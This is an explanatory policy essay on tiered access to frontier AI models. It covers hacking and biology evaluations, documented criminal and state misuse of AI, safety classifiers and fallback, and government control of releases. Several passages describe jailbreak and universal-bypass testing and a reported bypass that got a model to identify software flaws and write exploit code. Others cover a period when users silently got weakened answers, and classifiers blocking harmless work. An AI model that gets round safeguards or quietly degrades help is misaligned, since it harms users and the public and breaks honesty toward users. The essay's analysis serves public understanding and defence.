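But shell formation is the simplest trait to predict. A virus whose shell forms may still not infect people, spread between them or make them ill, and somebody would still have to make it. Anthropic had no human scores to compare with the models', and calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to predict the properties of new viral shells. The result has little bearing on beginners, who would struggle to make even an ordinary virus. It is more relevant to trained teams with a laboratory.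 In June Anthropic said its broad biology safeguards were partly a response to concern that "well-resourced malicious actors", whom it didn't identify, were trying to use its models for very risky research.

### Hacking

Biological work takes hands-on skill, such as keeping cells alive, while hacking is done on a computer. If a model can do every step of a hack, the user's lack of skill hardly matters. Tests of the model alone are therefore a better measure of how much it would help with hacking than with biology.

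The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has set them hacking tasks since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that a model must complete 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

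Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts. It also solved, in three of ten attempts, a simulation of industrial systems that the earlier version had failed to solve (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Nobody was defending these networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems that it had already got into. A later test partly weakens that caveat. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models captured it in every completed run without human help, using routes that the designers hadn't planned. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.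 AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

Anthropic's own tests also show rapid improvement. CyScenarioBench consists of hacking scenarios, and CVE Rediscovery concerns software flaws that are already in a public catalogue. Anthropic published these scores with Mythos 5.2 in November:

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
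|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 61% | none given |

The companies' CyScenarioBench scores come from different tasks, so the OpenAI figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Comparing Anthropic's models with each other is more useful. Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, beats it on both tests when the safeguards are off.

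Leaving hacking out of a general-purpose model's training probably won't keep it from learning to hack, because a model that gets better at understanding and repairing software tends to get better at breaking it too. Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5, released in July, for hacking, and attributes whatever hacking skill it has to general improvement.

None of these tests involved a beginner. Someone who can't hack at all presumably gains enormously from a model that can do the whole job, but they still have to choose a target, get around its safeguards and avoid arrest. The clearest evidence of what people have gained comes from one expert's work and from actual crimes.

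### One researcher and a cipher

HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers intended it to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

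Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. If a key's strength is halved from 128 bits to 64, the attacker needs about 18 billion billion times fewer steps. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

During the two years of review, many specialists looked for weaknesses without the model and none published this one, which gives a rough comparison. Mythos Preview needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a criminal gang or a state. The case is strong evidence that the model can help a skilled person, but not that an untrained person could have done the same, since somebody had to choose a worthwhile problem and recognise a real result. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did no harm and probably prevented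 some.

### Who has misused AI so far

Lone attackers have used AI to plan violence, but it is unclear how much it helped them. In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police found that the soldier had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI said the answers contained only information that was already public. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after asking an AI chatbot about explosives, according to federal investigators. Each attack injured several people but killed only the attacker. People made bombs long before chatbots existed, and neither case shows that the attacker needed AI.

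The evidence is much stronger for crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another criminal sold ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have built working ransomware without Claude.

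In early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. Amazon's security team thought the attacker was probably one person or a small group out for money (*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, 2026). When a target was well defended, the attacker gave up and looked for an easier one.

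Models far weaker than Mythos 5.2 have already given people with little training real help in doing harm. So far this has mostly led to more attacks on poorly protected victims. It is still unknown whether a beginner with one of the newest models could cause a disaster, such as shutting down a power grid.

States have used the same products. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed an operation against roughly thirty companies and government agencies to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work. North Korean workers also used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for their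 government.

These cases can't show what share of misuse comes from each type of actor. Companies see only what happens on their own servers, so someone who runs a downloaded model at home is much less likely to appear in their reports. Companies also choose what to publish, and they are less likely to catch a competent intelligence service than a careless thief.

These cases suggest that individuals are a reasonable target for limits on hacking, since one person with a subscription can now do work that used to take a team. None of the cases involves biology, where the evidence points more towards trained people with laboratories, many of whom work for institutions. The Chinese group was also using a commercial product. A company that wants to stop a hostile state from misusing its model has to restrict customers whose identity and purpose it can't check, and most of those customers are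 ordinary people.

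## How is the same model made available in stronger and weaker forms?

Fable and Mythos are the same model and differ only in the software around it, so Anthropic can restrict customers it knows nothing about without training a weaker model for them. It can also lift the restriction for a particular customer by changing a setting.

### One request, two users

Suppose a subscriber thinks a website's login page has a flaw and asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to break in. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system, first checks the message. According to Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, such checks run on every request.

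Writing exploits is one of the tasks Anthropic redirects, so the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The subscriber sees a notice about the switch, which Anthropic calls fallback. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5 instead. If the subscriber had asked how to repair the page, the classifier would normally have let the message through, and Fable would have answered at full strength. The classifiers also check what the model writes, which can catch a request that looked harmless.

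Opus has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too. The subscriber can then edit the message and try again, or apply for verified access. Anthropic also lets users turn off the automatic switching.

Now suppose the same request comes from a bank's penetration testers, whose job is to break into the bank's own systems and report the weaknesses. The bank has passed Anthropic's checks, and an administrator has given the testers access. Their request goes to Mythos 5.2, which is allowed to write exploits for them, and it writes one. The request itself doesn't show who owns the website or what will happen to the exploit, but verification provides some of that information.

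The testers still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities for everyone. If a tester asks about virology, the biology safeguards still apply, because the bank's verification covers only cybersecurity.

For a short time after Fable 5 came out in June, users who asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, got weaker answers without being told. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in the 319-page system card revealed the practice. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and switched to a visible fallback. The blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. The earlier policy was worse for honest users than an open refusal, because they couldn't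 know to check a secretly weakened answer or look for help elsewhere.

### The safety margin

A classifier that lets fewer dangerous requests through usually blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, in a zone around the dangerous material that it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

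Because harmful requests are rare, a wide margin blocks many harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly stops 1% of the rest blocks about 10,000 harmless requests. If catching 99 means wrongly stopping 10% of the rest, it blocks about 100,000, which is 90,000 more harmless requests blocked to catch nine more harmful ones. The right margin therefore depends on the subject. Ten thousand interruptions may be acceptable for stopping one serious attempt at a pandemic, and far too many for stopping one clumsy scam. Fallback also makes each mistake less serious, because the user still gets an answer from a fairly good model.

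In biology, dangerous research and useful research often look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. At launch, Anthropic avoided having to tell such cases apart by sending almost all biology questions to the weaker model. It said the alternative was to delay Fable's general release by weeks or months.

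Anthropic reported in June that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At that rate, someone with 20 sessions a month would see at most about one fallback. But the average includes both people who never work on security or biology and people who work on little else, and the second group often paid more for Fable but got Opus. The safeguards also affected ordinary office work. When Anthropic later ran Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, they interrupted some of the tasks, which each scored zero.

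### Can users get round the safeguards?

Some users try to trick a model into giving answers that its safeguards should block. The worst result would be a universal bypass, a single method that unlocks a range of dangerous tasks. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find one, and nobody did in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal bypass in a short first round of tests. Fable complied with none of the harmful hacking requests sent by another outside group, including some that used 30 publicly known bypass techniques.

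This is encouraging, but 1,000 hours is only about six months of full-time work for one person, and a criminal gang or an intelligence service could spend far more time. Developers are also most likely to have prepared for publicly known techniques. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal bypasses is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can spot them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

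A wide margin also helps because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. In June, Amazon researchers reported a method that Anthropic described as such a case, although the report led to the model's shutdown that month. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

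Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first is close to what researchers call uplift. A bypass that produces only what a free model would produce is not very serious by that standard.

Anthropic keeps users' exchanges for 30 days because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. It says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

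Large customers can avoid this. Under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, they will keep the data on infrastructure they control. Automated checks will still run there, but by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible companies can use the models with no data retention. Individuals have no such option, so they have less privacy than a large company even when both use the same model.

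### What later versions changed

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Most later changes have loosened the restrictions.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology requests are dangerous and retrained the classifier on them. In its tests, the number of biology requests that fell back from Fable to Opus 5 dropped by about 85%. After the change, questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork mostly reached Fable, while requests involving virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

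Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's coding tool should expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Fable can now look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still won't write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search for flaws in finished programs without their source code. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because the owner of a private program has its source code and an intruder usually doesn't. It works less well for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

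Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the underlying model had become better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. So as models improve, a developer may need better classifiers just to keep interruptions from increasing.

### How wide is the gap?

Outside the blocked subjects, Fable and Mythos are nearly the same. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 0.7 points below Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic ran the test in September, the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the difference could easily be chance. Fable 5.1 had scored 52.6%. For a scientist whose work never triggers the classifiers, being verified would have made almost no difference, while waiting ten weeks for the next version brought a model that scored about 22 points higher.

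The gap can be wider in coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic thinks Fable's results were probably lowered because Opus 4.8 did the tasks that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5, the public version, first on its general index, even with fallback switched on. It scored four points higher than Opus 4.8. But the access gap is large when a request triggers fallback. A Fable 5.2 subscriber whose hacking request is flagged in December 2026 gets help from a model that was already on sale before June.

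### Who can get the stronger form?

Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels. All of them include Mythos 5.2.

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person |
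| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual can therefore use Mythos 5.2 for security work, but only at the lowest level. Independent researchers, people who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, can apply. Applicants need a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their work. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, and it aims to decide within two days. Mythos costs extra on the cheapest paid plan.

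The bank's testers in the earlier example need Red Team Access. Their employer has to confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and uses phishing-resistant login protection. It also has to prove that it has a real security programme. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has at least two testers with recognised certificates, and can show public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Specialized Access involves an in-depth review with the US government.

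The case for weaker personal AI rests partly on the premise that institutions are easier to identify and deter than individuals. An identity check weakens that premise, because a researcher who has shown Anthropic a passport is also easy to identify. But the check does little to stop an attacker who expects to die or has stolen someone's account. Companies can guard against stolen accounts with controls that a person working alone may find hard to match. This is a better reason for Anthropic to keep individuals out of the higher levels than a general belief that companies are more trustworthy.

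Institutions aren't guaranteed access either, and a bug bounty hunter might get Mythos before a defence contractor does. Anthropic wrote in the October version of its rules that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might pass the capability on or use it for something else. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access.

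Others can benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for people to review, has run on Mythos since August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Verified firms can also apply to use Mythos on behalf of clients. The clients receive a finished report and never send the model a request, so they have little opportunity to misuse it.

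Access in biology is narrower. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and by September it had enrolled only the first participants. In November it announced that it had expanded the programme and invited biomedical research organisations to apply. The programme is for life science professionals, so an amateur with a home laboratory is unlikely to qualify. In the evidence on misuse, AI helped trained people with biology more than it helped beginners. Limiting access to professionals fits that evidence only if the checks can identify trained people with bad intentions, and a degree and a university post don't reveal intentions.

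OpenAI has similar arrangements, including a cybersecurity programme called Trusted Access for Cyber and a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the developer George Liu describes applying to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's, which he found similar. This suggests that OpenAI also admits people outside large companies. Its rules for biology are stricter. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers.

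### Giving defenders an advantage

These cybersecurity programmes are examples of differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders a capability earlier or in a stronger form than others. Like ordinary safeguards, differential access aims to keep a tool away from attackers, but it also aims to get the tool to defenders. If a developer denies the tool to everybody, defenders are left exposed to attackers who steal a strong model, build one, or download one that is nearly as good.

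The right approach depends partly on how dangerous the model is. If the risk is low, a developer can release it openly and help defenders adopt it, for example with free credits. If the risk is moderate, the developer can check who its users are and control which abilities each one gets. For the most dangerous models, it can deny access to nearly everyone. It might also keep the model to itself and offer simulated attacks as a service, so that a power company, for example, can learn where its defenses are weak without having access to the model.

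The approach also depends on how safely a defender could use the model and how many other people rely on that defender. A large cloud provider does well on both counts. A small hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may not have anyone who can operate the model, so it probably needs a finished product or outside help. A skilled volunteer who maintains widely used free software may protect millions of people, which is a good reason to give some individuals better access than most companies. Small businesses and the general public usually come last, but they benefit indirectly when the software they use becomes safer.

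Access to Mythos has moved along this scale. In April almost nobody could use it. By October Anthropic had set access levels for different types of defender, and ordinary Fable users could search source code for flaws. Each step let more defenders find and fix flaws, but it also let more attackers find them. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking, the defenders' early advantage lasts only until attackers can search equally well, so its value depends on how much defenders repair before then. Anthropic's $35 million fund for securing open-source software may therefore matter as much as the choice of who gets the model first.

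The idea works less well in biology. A researcher with early access to a strong biology model might design a vaccine faster, but somebody would still have to test it, manufacture it and inject it into people.

### Three tiers of AI

Toh and Jain (2026) propose a broader restriction in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The public would get a model that is less capable in general, rather than a frontier model with some subjects blocked, as Anthropic provides.

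Their first tier, AI for Learning, is for students, teachers and members of the public who want to understand AI. Anybody could use it anonymously and download the weights, and its developers would limit what it can do. The second tier, AI for Exploration, is for researchers, developers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with the model's capability. The third tier, Frontier AI, would be open only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, and the operator would record what they did. Regulators or independent bodies would decide which tier each system belongs in.

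They would judge each system on four axes: its capability, how much it does without supervision, how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest tier that any axis indicates:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage and safety)

Taking the maximum prevents a low score on one axis from hiding a high score on another. For example, a model that is very good at designing viruses but only answers direct questions might score 3 for capability, 1 for autonomy, 3 for domain and 2 for usage. The average is 2.25, which would round down to the second tier, but the maximum puts the model in the third.

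The rule gives a stranger result for an AI household assistant. Suppose the assistant runs on a small, ordinary model and, for months at a time, pays the bills, books repairs and argues with the electricity company without asking the owner about each step.

- **Capability:** 1, because the model is small and has no dangerous skills.
- **Autonomy:** 3. Toh and Jain use a scale from 0 to 4, on which a system that acts for long periods with delegated authority is at level 3, and they say that levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the third tier.
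- **Domain:** 1. Household bills are not on their list of high-consequence fields, which includes defence, aviation and financial markets.
- **Usage and safety:** 3, because any system offered for autonomous operation belongs at least in the third tier.

The assistant's highest score is 3, which puts it in the same tier as AI for defence and critical infrastructure. A private person could not simply download it or sign up for it. The same rule would also put Fable 5.2 in the third tier, because it can work for days and direct hundreds of other agents. Good safeguards could widen access within that tier but could not move the model to a lower one. Today's individual subscribers would lose access to Fable 5.2 unless the regulator counted them as vetted.

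Toh and Jain also express the relation between risk and access mathematically. Let *X* be how widely people can use a system, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anyone who wants to download it anonymously. Then

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where the limit *B* never rises as capability *C*, autonomy *A* or the consequences in its domain *D* increase, and never falls as demonstrated safety *S* increases. At a maximum capability, above which nobody should build the system at all, *B* reaches zero. Toh and Jain define *B* as the widest access that keeps the expected risk within a limit the regulator sets. But they don't specify how to calculate that risk, so the formula can't tell a regulator how much access the household assistant should have. It says only that a riskier system should never have wider access than a safer one.

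There is a reasonable case for openness in the first tier, because a small model can teach someone how AI works, where it makes mistakes and how to check its answers, while offering little to an attacker. But most people use AI mainly for practical questions, such as what a blood test means, whether a landlord can keep the deposit, or why a spreadsheet is wrong. A model that is good enough to teach someone about AI may still be wrong about the deposit, and the tenant may have no way to notice.

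The difference could be large for people who earn a living with AI. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41.3% of the projects and Opus 5.5, also a strong model, on 21.3%. A deliberately limited model would presumably do worse still. Even for ordinary work such as designing brochures, a freelancer restricted to the learning tier would compete with companies that have much more capable tools.

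The second tier could fill much of this gap. Under Toh and Jain's proposal, its less capable systems could be broadly available, possibly with open weights, while the more capable ones could require registration. If ordinary people could use that tier for everyday purposes, they would give up some anonymity but keep most of the practical help. They would still have weaker AI than institutions for work unrelated to weapons or hacking, which the argument from mass harm doesn't justify. Blocking particular subjects, as Fable does, fits that argument better, provided the classifiers work reliably.

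## Who decides which users get the strongest models?

Toh and Jain propose that regulators or independent bodies decide who can use which AI. In April 2026, Anthropic decided by itself who could use Mythos Preview. By July the White House had reportedly taken over much of that decision, although Congress had passed no law giving it the job.

### Anthropic picks its partners

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Other organisations privately lobbied the company for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. In early June Anthropic expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, but it was still working on a formal programme for deciding who else would qualify.

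A security firm with Mythos could find flaws that a rival without it would miss, so Anthropic's decisions about access could affect which firms did well. Anthropic also had money at stake. Selective access let it sell a powerful model while keeping the model away from most attackers, and the company was considering going public.

An article in Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, objected to leaving such decisions to industry when one company's choice could compromise the world's digital infrastructure. It cited reports that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. If so, the partner list protected the public less than it seemed. But the model would have needed the same protection if a government had chosen the partners, so the reported break-in is a better argument for security rules than for having someone else choose. In April, no public body had a procedure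 for choosing partners, and waiting for one would have shortened defenders' head start.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump nearly signed an executive order on frontier models in late May but postponed it, Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days to test each model. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from a free-market think tank, says Trump dropped that plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China.

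The final order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of the models' hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes this framework as voluntary and not to be read as a licensing requirement. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence.

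Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, a term the order never defines, and not before public release, as news reports often said. The order limits how long the government can have access to a model before the partners do, but it sets no deadline for public release, so a developer and the government could agree to withhold a model from the public indefinitely.

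### The June shutdown

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

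The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead on AI, gave the government's side. He said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

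Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass added. In its tests, three less capable models (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the government's action had a factual basis.

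On the published evidence, Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. But Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in the report, so it can't show what a more persistent attacker might have got out of Fable with the same method. An official worried about that could reasonably have wanted the gap closed first. The letter's inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because that model already came without some of Fable's safeguards, and a way around them made little difference to what its users could do.

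On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a selected group of American organisations. Fable 5, the safer version, stayed unavailable to the public until 1 July.

### Acting without an agreed threshold

After the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypass. Two possible standards give opposite answers in the Fable case:

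- **Withdraw a model if a bypass gives users dangerous help they couldn't get from models already on sale.** Amazon's report would not have met this standard, if Anthropic's tests were right.
- **Withdraw a model if any bypass produces hacking help that the safeguards should have blocked.** The report would have met this one. But Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses, so under this standard hardly any strong model could stay on sale.

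The second standard would also have applied to many companies. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

That difference in treatment invited suspicion about the administration's motives, because Anthropic was already fighting it in court. In February and March, after a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems, the government had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. None of this proves that the letter was a punishment, but when officials act without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell a punishment from a safety measure, and a company acting in good faith can't know what it must fix.

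An agreed threshold would have told the two sides what to test, but it would not have settled everything, since they also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic published its four-part scale for scoring bypasses only on 30 June, and writing a standard after the incident is as much a problem for a company as for a government. One part of the scale gives a low score to a bypass that adds little to existing tools, the same argument Anthropic made in its own defence.

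### Customers the government approves

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to about 20 customers, all of whom the Trump administration had approved (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI did not name the customers.

OpenAI gave two compatible explanations that day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. In its announcement, the company said the model did not cross its risk threshold but might have unforeseen risks, which was partly why it was releasing the model in phases. OpenAI added that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", and that it expected wider availability within weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

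Critics objected to how officials were making these decisions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said appointees were deciding company by company, without a law or any oversight. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they now needed, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system".

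In July the news channel CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said approval would run through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

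Anthropic's October access rules fit neither account exactly. They describe a review with the government for the highest access level and checks by Anthropic for the others. If the government does approve everyone on the lists, applicants can't learn that from the rules.

### The secret framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished at the start of August, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Basic questions were still open in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

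On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the terms for joining Gold Eagle and the legal authority for these arrangements. It then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) says the records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

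The government cited three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. The exemption for deliberations looks weakest, because courts have generally refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they apply. The other two may be enough to justify withholding the document without it.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry American officials most. But neither risk explains why the public can't know who the trusted partners are or what law the government relies on. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could classify the tests and still publish a rough measure, such as computing power, that developers could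 use to judge whether to expect a review.

Secrecy also creates a gap between institutions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days after the government's refusal, and outsiders had no published standard for judging the release.

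### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's export rules cover goods and "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

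Rozenshtein thought the legal basis for the June letter was at least plausible, depending on what the government was trying to control. The model's weights fit the law best. But subscribers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers best able to fix the problem. The model's answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

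It is much less clear that the rules cover access itself, meaning any use of the running model. They have traditionally not covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover such use, which suggests its members thought existing law did not.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is more sceptical than Rozenshtein. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable made possible. Commerce could argue that heavy use of a model amounts to obtaining it, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the department's rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United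 States as an export of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code with a lot of work. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave a court much less reason to rule on them. The government has a fairly good claim to stop a developer from sending weights abroad, and a much weaker one to decide which foreigners may use a model in an American data centre. Neither claim would let it stop an American citizen from using Fable. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users.

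### Licensing without a statute

A licensing system requires developers to get permission before releasing a product. Congress has not created one for AI models, and the June order disclaims any intention to do so. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that one exists anyway. In its account, no single step created the system, but a developer that has watched the government shut down Fable can hardly treat the next request as optional.

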